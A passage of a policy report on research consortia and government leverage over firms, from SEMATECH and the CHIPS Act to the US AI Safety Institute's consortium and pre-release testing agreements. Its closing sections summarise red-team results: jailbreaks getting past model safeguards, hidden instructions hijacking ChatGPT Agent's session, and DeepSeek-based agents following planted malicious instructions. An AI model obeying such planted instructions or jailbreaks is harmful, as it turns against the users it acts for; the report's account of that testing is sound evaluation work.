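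Flamm and Wang then extended the data to 1998 and added 46 companies. The estimates did not become more precise, even with the extra data. Without weights, the estimated effect of membership ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a cut of 6.5 points, depending on which kinds of firm they included. With weights, it was a cut of about 2.3 to 3.7 points. When they used a method designed to remove a known bias in regressions that use last year's spending to explain this year's, most of the results lost statistical significance.

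The effect also seemed to change over time. In several of Flamm and Wang's estimates, the gap between members and other firms was largest in 1998. Chip technology had begun to advance markedly faster in the mid-1990s, as Flamm later described in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009). Flamm and Wang speculate that SEMATECH's members had already invested in the faster pace, while other firms had to spend heavily to catch up.

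They conclude, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is best read as a rough illustration, because it comes from six companies and a method whose results change with the sample.

Even a reliable estimate would not have settled which hypothesis was right, because a fall in spending is compatible with both commitment and sharing. Firms that jointly commit to a research budget will reduce it if spillovers are small, as in the example with β at 0.2. Flamm and Wang also reject the claim that sharing removes the case for a subsidy. An inventor rarely captures the whole value of an invention to its users, so society may benefit from more research than firms will pay for, even when no knowledge leaks to rivals.

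Sharing can also increase research. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of preliminary work before they can start a $20 million project of their own, which would bring in $40 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $40 million, so neither starts. If they split the cost of one set of preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit. Their combined research rises from nothing to $70 million, even though they have avoided all duplication. Irwin and Klenow had assumed that SEMATECH's research replaced an equal amount of a member's own, and acknowledged that the analysis would be more complicated if it did not. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, a theoretical paper that lets firms do shared research and their own at the same time, finds that the two reinforce each other.

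### What members got from SEMATECH

In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link, Teece and Finan (1996) examined whether members received good value for their dues, which a fall in research spending does not show. They asked the companies about a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993 and calculated the rate of return members had earned on their investment.

The companies had never kept consistent records of these benefits. Flamm and Wang explain that some gave the researchers figures that were partly guesses, while others declined to guess and the study counted their benefits as zero. Link, Teece and Finan therefore thought they had probably underestimated the return. The zeros lower the estimate, but a manager who had championed SEMATECH might have guessed too high. Intel, for example, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production,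 in return for about $17 million a year. The study did not estimate benefits to non-members or the public, so it cannot show whether the federal grant was worthwhile.

According to Flamm and Wang, John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral thesis instead used share prices to examine how investors reacted when SEMATECH announced a technical advance. Shares of members that both made chips and built systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly, while shares of specialised chip makers such as Intel hardly moved. Irwin and Klenow's sample contained only specialised chip makers, so it may have missed the companies that gained the most. Some non-members' shares also rose, which suggests that part of the benefit spilled over to them.

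The most direct evidence came from members' behaviour. After the public subsidy ended in 1996, they kept paying for SEMATECH, and paid more than before. The only finding Flamm and Wang consider certain is that a substantial share of members must have thought the consortium worth its cost. The continued payments also suggest that by 1996 the government could have obtained little by threatening to withdraw the grant. They do not prove that the grant was unnecessary in 1987, when nobody knew whether the rivals could work together.

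Later research looked at technology instead of budgets. Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner (2019), in *Between Promise and Performance*, mapped research alliances among chip companies worldwide from 1986 to 2001. They scored each firm by how well connected it was, giving more weight to alliances with well-connected firms. They measured its technology by the smallest circuit features it could make.

SEMATECH members and non-members had similar positions in the network in 1986. Members then became much better connected, even excluding the links SEMATECH itself created between them. Between 1992 and 1995, members led other firms by about 19 points on a technology scale of 1 to 104, after adjusting for size and nationality. The lead fell to about 10 points after adjusting for members' connections, so alliances may explain part of it.

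The members' technological lead was smaller after the Defense Department left. This could mean that public support had helped, but SEMATECH admitted foreign firms at about the same time. In a stricter test that compared each firm with its own record over time, membership was associated with a gain of about ten points, but there was only weak evidence that alliances explained the gain. Whetsell and colleagues make no causal claim. Successful firms attract more partners, and stronger firms may have been more likely to join SEMATECH.

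### Japanese consortia

SEMATECH was a single consortium with 14 members, too small a sample to show what makes consortia work. Japan's government had sponsored many. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found that firms that frequently joined them spent more on research and got more out of it. Irwin and Klenow had found the opposite for spending.

In a larger study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara compiled a nearly complete list of the joint research projects between companies that the Japanese government helped set up from 1980 to 1992. They matched about 145 of these consortia to data on the firms involved. Japan's patent office identified the patent classes that corresponded to each project's aims. They then counted each participant's patent applications in those classes before, during and after the project,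 and compared them with those of research-intensive Japanese firms that had not taken part.

The economists also counted patents granted in the United States, because a Japanese firm might patent minor ideas at home. A firm had to translate and rewrite its application for the American office, so it was likely to file there only for its more promising inventions.

Patenting rose among both participants and outsiders, but more among participants. Outsiders' patenting may have risen because officials had picked fields that were already growing, or because some results leaked. In the closest like-for-like comparison, taking part raised a firm's American patents in the field by only about 5%, much less than simpler comparisons had implied.

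Participants' lead in patenting stopped growing, or shrank, between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were coming to an end, and then grew again. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms therefore withheld useful discoveries until the project was over and then patented them in their own names. The firms may also have needed time to develop the shared knowledge in their own laboratories. In either case, a government's rule about who owns the results may influence when firms reveal them.

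Economists' models predict that consortia do better when spillovers among members are large and competition between them is mild. To estimate the potential for spillovers, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared members' patent portfolios. They scored each pair of firms on a scale from 0, for no patent fields in common, to 1, for patents in the same fields in the same proportions. The average consortium scored 0.47. Firms patented more after joining consortia whose members worked on similar technologies. This held when the researchers compared the same firm across different consortia, which makes it less likely that able firms had simply joined better projects.

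To measure rivalry, they counted how often two consortium members sold the same product, using market-share data for 591 narrowly defined products. Greater rivalry was generally associated with fewer patents, but the link was weak, losing statistical significance in the strictest test and changing direction in a smaller sample. Japanese officials had often avoided putting direct rivals together, so the data contained few consortia made up mostly of close competitors.

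A survey of research managers covered how 53 of the consortia worked. Those that did more basic research produced clearly better results. Centralised management made no clear difference, despite the fame of the VLSI project's joint laboratory. A consortium's budget was only weakly and unreliably related to its results. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they admit that their budget figures were poor. They had to assume that firms split the money equally, and they could not see the parallel projects that many firms ran in-house.

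The Japanese and American findings on spending may both be right. Japanese officials tended to assemble firms with complementary skills, so one firm's work could make another's more worthwhile. SEMATECH's members made similar products and shared many manufacturing problems, so they had more duplication to remove. They also wanted results quickly. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a later study of consortium design, reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years.

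Patent counts are an imperfect measure of what the Japanese public received for its money. Some patented inventions are worthless, and the counts leave out knowledge that firms share freely or keep secret. The study gives better evidence about which consortia did well than about whether the programme as a whole was worth its cost.

### What the results may mean for safety research

These studies measured research spending, profits, patents, share prices and the size of circuit features. None measured safety, so we can only infer whether their findings apply to safety research by AI developers. Whether they apply probably depends on who benefits from the research.

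Some safety findings would help every developer. If Larch, the invented AI company, developed and published a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users, its rivals could use the test for almost nothing. This resembles the example with a spillover of 0.8, so a consortium with compulsory contributions might raise total effort. The Japanese evidence on basic research is consistent with this.

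Safety research may also have a benefit that the model omits. A serious accident at one company could lead to public distrust or new restrictions for all of them, so Larch's research protects its rivals' business as well as its own. Firms that set a budget together would have reason to count that benefit. Companies might need a subsidy to join, though, because they would be tempted to let others pay for the research. If so, a government would have more leverage over safety research than over work that firms would share anyway.

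Safety can also be a selling point. If hospitals choose Larch because its models make fewer dangerous mistakes, Larch gains customers at its rivals' expense, and the case is closer to a spillover of 0.2. Companies that set their safety budgets together might then agree, openly or not, to spend less on safety and earn more. A government could guard against this by requiring a minimum safety budget and by forbidding the consortium to limit the safety work members do on their own.

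The theory is least helpful when safety work causes delay. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research always makes production cheaper, but a safety test may give a company a reason to delay a release, and a company that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Members could agree to wait for one another, but an outsider could take their customers in the meantime, and the agreement might expose them to an antitrust suit. These studies give no reason to think that paying for joint research would make firms act on unwelcome findings. Getting firms to act would probably require a condition on their conduct or a regulation that also bound outsiders.

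Irwin and Klenow's result suggests a further risk, that a safety set-aside could replace safety work members would otherwise have done themselves. If five developers each spend $10 million on the same safety test and a consortium takes it over for $10 million, together they can save $40 million. The saving does no harm if the five tests would have been identical. But separate teams might have used different methods and found different faults, so repeated work can be worth more in safety than in chip manufacturing. A government would need to know how much each member spent on safety before joining, and on what, to tell whether the set-aside had added to that work or replaced it.

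## Contract consortia and the CHIPS Act, 2015–2025

Companies joined SEMATECH and its predecessors to do research together. During the 2010s the US Defense Department built up a different kind of consortium, whose members compete for the department's contracts while a management firm handles the paperwork. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021 the department committed $24.3 billion through these consortia, about $8 billion a year, compared with roughly $100 million a year for SEMATECH. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chip makers $39 billion in subsidies, with conditions that included childcare requirements and limits on expansion in China.

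### How the Pentagon came to buy through consortia

In 1989 Congress temporarily allowed DARPA to fund research through other transactions, which are agreements exempt from most procurement rules. It later made this authority permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department, and expanded it to cover prototypes and production. GAO reported in 2025 that spending on prototype and production agreements had grown from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

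DARPA officials told GAO for a 2022 audit that firms in the 1990s had formed their own consortia, signed agreements with one another and usually elected one member to deal with the agency. DARPA has made no such awards since then, because it can find researchers without help and does not want to pay a management firm. The Army, by contrast, accounted for 87% of the prototype money that went through consortia between 2019 and 2021. Most of the 28 consortia that received awards in those years were formed in 2014 or later. Advanced Technology International (ATI), a non-profit management firm, ran consortia that received $19.1 billion.

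An award typically goes through these steps:

1. A military contracting office signs a base agreement with the management firm, which negotiates general terms on behalf of the consortium. They cover matters such as patents, data and security.
2. The office writes a request for proposals, and the firm sends it to the members, who generally pay dues for access to such requests.
3. Members submit proposals, and the firm checks that they are complete.
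4. Government officials choose a winner and settle the terms of the project.
5. The office usually awards the project to the management firm, which signs a second agreement with the winner and passes on the money.
6. After a successful competitive prototype, officials can go straight to a production order.

A prototype agreement must also meet one of four legal conditions. The most common is a significant role for a "nontraditional" contractor, a category meant to attract companies that avoid defence work. The category is broad enough to include Microsoft and AstraZeneca, according to GAO's 2025 list of the largest recipients.

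Officials valued the larger pool of bidders. Space Force staff told GAO that they received 20 proposals for one project instead of the usual seven. In an Army project on low-light cameras, consortium membership made it easier for rival companies to share information about a common interface. But the members seldom did research together. In the three years that GAO studied, only one consortium held a research agreement, worth $34.6 million. Under it, 11 shipyards looked for cheaper ways to build and repair ships and shared the results with the whole industry.

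A base agreement lets an official set safety terms for hundreds of members in one negotiation, but each member can ask to change those terms when it negotiates its own project. If the Army wrote a base agreement that let public testers examine any AI model a member supplied, Larch, the invented AI developer, could still ask to have that clause removed for its project.

### The auditors' findings

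GAO calculated that the department paid management firms between 0.7% and 21.3% of the money committed under 12 agreements, with generally lower rates on the largest ones. Contracting staff on two agreements said the firm's pay rose with the price of a project, so it had no incentive to help the government bargain the price down. Those staff and several other offices did their own cost analysis.

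The department also had trouble saying where the money went, because the federal contracts database usually recorded the management firm as the recipient. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Other Transactions Awarded Through Consortiums* (2021) examined 13 base agreements valued at $24.6 billion. Seven Army entries recorded at $22.4 billion were really 503 projects worth $8 billion, according to a passage from the audit in Acquisition Talk's *DoDIG finds issues in OT reporting, consortium mgmt fees, and more* (2021).

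Officials added new fields to the database in 2022. GAO found that 84% of the relevant records for 2023 and 2024 correctly named the member doing the work, while the rest still named the management firm. Part of the problem was that when an office adds a project by amending the base agreement, the database copies the old entry and leaves no room for the new company's name. GAO lists its recommendation to track the money each consortium receives as only partially addressed, and four of the DoD Inspector General's recommendations remain open.

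Contracting officers kept the missing names in their own files, so the department could check whether a particular company had kept its promises. Checking a condition across hundreds of projects would have been much harder. Despite these gaps, the Secretary of Defense made other transactions the default for certain software programmes in March 2025, and in April the President ordered the department to prefer them more generally. Officials did not have to use a consortium, and by 2024 they were already awarding more prototype money directly ($9.1 billion) than through consortia ($7.0 billion).

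### The vaccine contracts of 2020

When Covid-19 arrived, the Army already had a base agreement with a medical defence consortium that ATI managed. The health department lacked the staff and the legal authority to buy vaccines on the scale it wanted, so it worked with the Army. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that $7.2 billion had gone through ATI by March 2021, nearly all of it to five drug companies. ATI kept about 0.12% for its services.

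The Army sent consortium members a request for proposals on June 9, 2020, and 42 days later directed ATI to issue an agreement to Pfizer. U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) set Pfizer's payment at $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each. Under the agreement, the order counted as a prototype because Pfizer would demonstrate that it could make and ship a vaccine on that scale during a pandemic.

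The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 normally governs inventions that companies make with federal research money. The company can own the invention, but the government gets a free licence to use it. The government can also "march in" and have the invention licensed to others, for example if the owner does not make it available on reasonable terms. No agency had used that power by 2020, though agencies could still threaten to use it.

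Pfizer's agreement replaced the base agreement's articles on patents and data. Pfizer would own any invention it made during the project and could keep it as a trade secret. The government received no licence to Pfizer's inventions, and the agreement expressly ruled out march-in rights. The government could use Pfizer's data only as needed to carry out the agreement and distribute the doses. If officials asked for extra security measures, Pfizer could decide whether to adopt them.

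The Army's vaccine contract with Pfizer has a heading for safety and environmental requirements with nothing under it. But the government would pay only for doses of a vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or authorised, and Pfizer had to share the FDA's formal responses and inspection notices. The Army could therefore leave safety to the FDA. Frontier AI models had no such regulator, so a similar contract with an AI developer would have had to include its own safety tests.

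### Whether speed required the concessions

NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* quotes Robin Feldman, a law professor who studies the drug industry, as saying that the government was "giving away the store". A health department spokesperson replied that the government had not paid for the vaccine's research and so had no claim to the inventions. The spokesperson added that the most critical need was to get safe and effective doses as quickly as possible.

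The first of these arguments is a good defence of the Pfizer agreement. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had started clinical trials with their own money and could sell to other governments, so American officials had little leverage over their patents. The argument does not work for agreements that did pay for research. In *Other Transaction Agreements*, Ardizzone and Love (2020), of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, reviewed four other transactions related to Covid-19. Three removed the duty to offer inventions on reasonable terms and narrowed the government's march-in rights, and the fourth avoided the Bayh-Dole Act altogether. The health department and the Pentagon had signed these agreements directly with companies, so the concessions came from the flexibility of other transactions, not from the use of a consortium.

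The argument from speed is weaker. Two of the four agreements dated from September 2018, before the Covid-19 pandemic. Moderna's vaccine contract, which appears to have been an ordinary procurement contract, kept the Bayh-Dole protections in full. The government also bought its next 200 million Pfizer doses under ordinary contracts. Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million, so it did not qualify for a production order under the prototype agreement.

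GAO found that the median time from request to award was 54 days for six vaccine agreements, compared with nearly ten months for 11 earlier defence prototypes that also used other transactions and about nine months for 129 weapon system contracts. These samples were small or covered very different purchases, but they suggest that other transactions are not inherently fast. The Army moved quickly in 2020 because it had a base agreement ready, an emergency law let lower-ranking officials approve the awards, and some companies began work before they had agreed all the terms. None of this required the government to give up patent rights. Companies might still have insisted on that, and officials who needed a vaccine urgently would have found it hard to refuse.

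### Conditions in the CHIPS Act

Chip makers wanted the government's money in 2022 more than Pfizer had in 2020. New factories cost billions of dollars, and several foreign governments were offering their own subsidies. Congress wrote the main conditions for funding into the law. *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes the strictest. For ten years after receiving a grant, a company must avoid any significant transaction that materially expands its chip-making capacity in China or another "foreign country of concern". If it breaks this rule, the Commerce Department must recover the full grant.

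A second rule lets the department recover money from a company that knowingly does joint research with certain foreign entities, or licenses technology to them, when the technology raises national security concerns. This rule dates from the January 2021 law that created the programme, and Congress added the ten-year rule in 2022, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Semiconductor incentives*.

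The department still had to decide what the two rules meant in practice. The Semiconductor Industry Association supported the aim, but its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) complained that the department's draft went beyond the statute and would restrict ordinary business. The final version specified more precisely which related companies counted. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, the ten-year rule uses a definition from tax law that generally requires 80% ownership. A Chinese joint venture in which the recipient held 60% would therefore usually fall outside the recipient's corporate group.

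The U.S. Code's *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America* sets several more conditions for applicants. An applicant must already have an offer of support from a state or local government, and must show that it can keep the factory running without further federal aid for it. It needs a plan for handling security risks in its supply chain and, if it makes or packages chips, procedures against counterfeits. It must also have committed to "worker and community investment", including training and programmes to employ disadvantaged people. Congress told the department to assign staff to check that recipients kept their promises to disadvantaged people, and to keep enough of those staff in place until it had spent 95% of the money.

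The department added its own terms when it invited applications in February 2023. A company that wanted more than $150 million had to submit a plan for affordable childcare for its factory and construction workers. It also had to agree to share part of any profits that greatly exceeded its own forecast, up to 75% of its grant. Officials said the childcare plans would help companies find enough workers, while critics said such demands would make factories slower and more expensive to build.

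Congress barred companies from spending CHIPS Act grants on share buybacks or dividends. This ban has little effect by itself, because a company can spend the grant on a factory and use the money saved to buy its own shares. The department therefore gave preference to applicants that promised to avoid all buybacks for five years. Americans for Financial Reform (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, welcomed the policy as a sign that public money should serve the public.

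Most of these terms appeared in the signed awards in some form. In November 2024 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC accepted up to $6.6 billion and agreed to share excess profits and to forgo buybacks for five years, with some exceptions. Intel signed for up to $7.9 billion the same month and made a similar promise on buybacks. It had also said it would improve its childcare benefits. Large subsidies can evidently secure promises about a company's finances and its treatment of workers. Neither Congress nor the department used the subsidies to ask for safety terms in the sense used here. The conditions concerned security, domestic production, labour and the use of public money.

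### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The January 2021 law also required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of public bodies and private firms that would do research and build prototypes. The 2022 act provided about $11 billion for the centre and other chip research. SEMATECH was the obvious model, but the new centre was to serve start-ups and universities as well as large manufacturers.

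The department wanted an independent non-profit to run the centre, so in 2023 it appointed a committee to choose the first trustees. The non-profit became known as Natcast, and companies and universities could join as members. Natcast planned three main facilities: one in Albany, New York, for printing the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light; one in Sunnyvale, California, for chip design; and one in Tempe, Arizona, for making and packaging trial chips. These would let start-ups test designs on equipment they could not afford to buy.

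On January 16, 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department signed a long-term funding agreement with Natcast. In August, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, declared the agreement invalid and took back control of up to $7.4 billion. Lutnick argued that officials had in effect created a government corporation, which only Congress can authorise. He also called Natcast a "slush fund" for people close to the previous administration. Natcast soon laid off most of its staff.

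The legal dispute arose because Congress had ordered the department to establish a centre but had not named an operator or explained how to create one. The department could therefore remove Natcast without asking Congress to abolish the centre. In 2026 the law still required the centre, but the centre no longer had its independent operator.

Natcast also relied more on the government than SEMATECH did. SEMATECH's members had paid half the costs and could carry on without the grant. Natcast's members had barely begun to pay when it lost its public funding, so they had much less to protect. An AI research consortium with a safety set-aside would face the same danger if nearly all its money came from one department.

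### From grants to shares

Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that some of the earlier CHIPS awards were too generous and that the department was renegotiating them. In the largest change, the government agreed in August to take about 9.9% of Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for the shares, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make chips for the military.

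Under the 2024 award, Intel would have received its money as it completed parts of its factories. The new deal removed those milestones, so Intel got the $5.7 billion sooner. The department also gave up profit sharing on the $2.2 billion it had already paid. The public could still gain if Intel's share price rose, but officials could no longer withhold payments if Intel fell behind on a factory.

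The shares gave the government little influence. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A government could in principle use a large shareholding to demand safety tests or a product delay, but these terms made the US government a mostly passive owner.

Intel's revised agreement kept the ban on spending the money on buybacks or dividends and the limits on expansion in certain countries. Congress set those terms, and the department could not waive them. It could remove the milestones and the profit sharing, which it had negotiated itself. Counsel Stack's text of the incentives section, current through a law passed by the 2025–2026 Congress, shows no amendment since October 2024. The statutory conditions therefore stayed in force through a change of president and a complete change in the form of Intel's subsidy.

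In December 2025 the department applied the new approach to research money when it provisionally agreed to give up to $150 million to xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for chip-printing machines, in return for shares. The government's return would depend mainly on the success of this one company, whereas a consortium spreads its results among its members.

### Federal land for AI data centres

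AI developers needed electricity and building permits more urgently than subsidies, and President Biden tried to use federal land as leverage. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, he ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each identify at least three sites for large AI data centres. Private companies would lease the land, pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use.

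The order also directed the departments to require companies, as a condition of their leases, to protect their facilities and AI models against theft and sabotage, and to help the government assess the national security risks of the models developed there. The second duty was an access term and, unlike any condition in the CHIPS Act, applied to the models themselves.

The offer was attractive mainly because the government promised to speed up permits and connections to the power grid. But companies could build on private land without accepting the duties. A week after Biden's order, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project they said would cost up to $500 billion. Its first site was on private land in Abilene, Texas.

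President Trump left Biden's order in force for six months. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites and asked developers for their views. On July 23, before any company had signed a lease under Biden's terms, Trump revoked the order. His replacement still offered federal land and promised faster permits, but did not require companies to help evaluate their models.

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and these duties would have bound a developer only once it signed a lease. Trump could therefore cancel them without negotiating with anyone or asking Congress. Signed leases would have been harder to undo, because revoking an order does not by itself change a contract. Even then, a later administration could have agreed to drop terms the developer never wanted, as happened with Intel.

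## The US AI Safety Institute's consortium and testing agreements, 2023–2026

President Biden's land order would have exchanged federal sites for help assessing AI models. His administration had already obtained some of that help without offering land or money. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before release. The institute also had a research consortium of more than 200 organisations, which required much less of its members.

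The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. The department set up the institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order also required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

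### The consortium's terms

NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and launched it in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists, which joined at the launch, put the membership at over 200 (FAS, 2024). Membership later passed 280. Members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities, non-profits, and state and local governments.

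NIST described the consortium's purpose as laying the foundations for "a new measurement science in AI safety". A model asked to break into a computer network might fail in one laboratory's test, which allows ten minutes and no tools, but succeed in another's, which allows a day and a set of hacking programs. Without an agreed method, an official could learn little from either result about how the model compares with others.

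Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and received no federal money under it. In its original call, NIST asked for expertise in areas such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), and for models, data, products or facilities. Membership is now open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

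A frontier developer can therefore qualify by lending a few specialists. These published terms do not require it to submit a model for testing, report an accident or delay a release. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the current agreement has members announce that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium could still produce a joint standard, but its members would be free to ignore it.

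The members began with five working groups, which covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content (such as faked pictures), capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. In 2024 NIST published guidance on several of these subjects, including a catalogue of generative AI's risks and a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST took public comments on these documents, so the consortium's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026, it did not name any test or standard that the members had completed.

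### The change of government

In February 2025, staff at the institute feared that the new administration would cut it heavily. Fortune (2025) pointed out that such cuts would seem inconsistent with the praise that Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had given NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing. The government kept the institute but changed its purpose.

Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracking its origin, and had assigned one working group to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

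The old agreement had asked for expertise in safety but had not required developers to make their models safer, so the revision released companies from few real duties. It affected the choice of research more. For example, a university team that had joined to study discrimination by AI systems could no longer point to that subject in its agreement with NIST.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to be the industry's main contact with the government for testing, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American ones. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised this narrower view of risk, which it also found in other countries' research agendas. It argued that governments were turning away from the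 best-documented harms, such as bias and discrimination, because they did not consider these threats to the nation.

The criticism is partly fair, but tests of whether models can help with weapons still count as safety terms in the sense used here. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the TRAINS taskforce, one part of the work that grew after the renaming. The taskforce brings together specialists from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health to test AI models for dangers to national security.

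### The consortium in 2026

On May 29, 2026, almost a year after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name, NIST dropped it from the consortium's name too, calling it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST also called for new members and gave the consortium a broader mission that included promoting the use of American AI. It expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped.

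Six task groups replaced the original five:

- One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to the private bodies that set standards.
- One develops tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in an existing NIST programme.
- One looks for gaps in the methods of AI evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on false information, leaks of sensitive data, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models.
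- One writes templates for documenting models, data and tests.
- One, revived from the earlier consortium, covers chemical and biological security.

Several of these groups work on safety but call it something else. The zero drafts may matter most to developers because a customer or regulator could later adopt the finished standard and require developers to follow it, though NIST itself can't require this.

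Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The clearest conduct condition NIST has described in the amendment concerns publicity. Members may describe their part in the consortium only in a short approved statement, though they may also repost NIST's announcements. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against members that go further, and it asks to review members' opinion articles before publication. NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, but the rule could also discourage members from telling the public that the consortium was neglecting a danger.

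### What the testing agreements provide

The institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

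In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The 2024 announcement had referred to "safety risks" and "safety improvements", while the new one referred to national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international competition.

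Early access gives a developer time to fix problems the testers find. If CAISI discovers in March that Larch's next model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and Larch plans to release it in April, the company has a month to retrain the model or add a filter. Withdrawing that knowledge would be much harder after millions of people had used the model. But the testers may have only days or weeks, and the company may still be changing the model while they work.

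The agreements also cover testing after release, which can catch some of the problems missed in the first round. Users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and a developer may connect the model to email, payment systems or other software that makes its mistakes more serious.

Testers also need to know whether a model refuses a dangerous request because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose Larch's model declines 95 of 100 questions about growing a deadly virus, but a version without that training might answer 80 of them correctly. The refusals are evidence about the safeguards, while the correct answers show what a thief or a determined user could get by defeating them. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests that they do not always do so.

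Some tests must take place on classified systems because the questions themselves, such as a problem in nuclear weapon design, may contain secrets. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through TRAINS. A developer cannot buy classified testing from a private firm, but secrecy may prevent the government from telling the developer exactly what its model got right.

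### What the tests found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Results from only a minority of these evaluations are public.

The first published test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. Before the release, the American and British institutes tested its biological, hacking and software skills and tried to defeat its safeguards. It solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. In most cases these got past the safeguards built into the version they tested.

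The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way. It solved 45% of the hacking challenges, including three that none of the comparison models had solved. Both sets of results appeared after the models went on sale, about four weeks later for Claude and two for o1, so they could inform the public only after release. The institutes called their findings preliminary. Anyone could have run the public hacking challenges on the day of release.

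Later work showed more clearly what access can yield. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these with instructions hidden from the user to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. Anthropic also gave the American and British testers access to its safeguards during development, and reported that their attacks led it to restructure part of its defences instead of patching individual faults.

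The companies reported these repairs, and they had an interest in showing that cooperation worked. The ChatGPT Agent case is still good evidence, because the testers found a specific flaw and the company changed the product. It was also the easiest kind of finding for a company to accept, since OpenAI lost little by fixing a security flaw quickly and would have lost far more if the testers had found the model too dangerous to sell. No published case shows a developer cancelling a release, or delaying one for long, because CAISI asked it to.

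CAISI's harshest published findings concerned Chinese models that anyone could download, so it could test them without an agreement with their developers. In September 2025 it reported on several models from DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These differences are large, but CAISI also had instructions to help American AI win customers, and it had not published a test of an American model on the same scale.

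### Refusal and withdrawal

A company can refuse to sign a testing agreement. Nextgov describes the earlier ones as voluntary, and neither of NIST's announcements lists Meta or Amazon, which also train large models. Neither announcement mentions a penalty, a notice period for leaving or a power to hold back a model's release.

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which normally record what two sides intend to do and do not create duties that a court would enforce. A company that had signed one could therefore probably withhold a model or end the arrangement without breaking the law. It would lose the testers' advice and might annoy officials who also buy its products, but the government could not fine it, and CAISI had made no payments that it could demand back.

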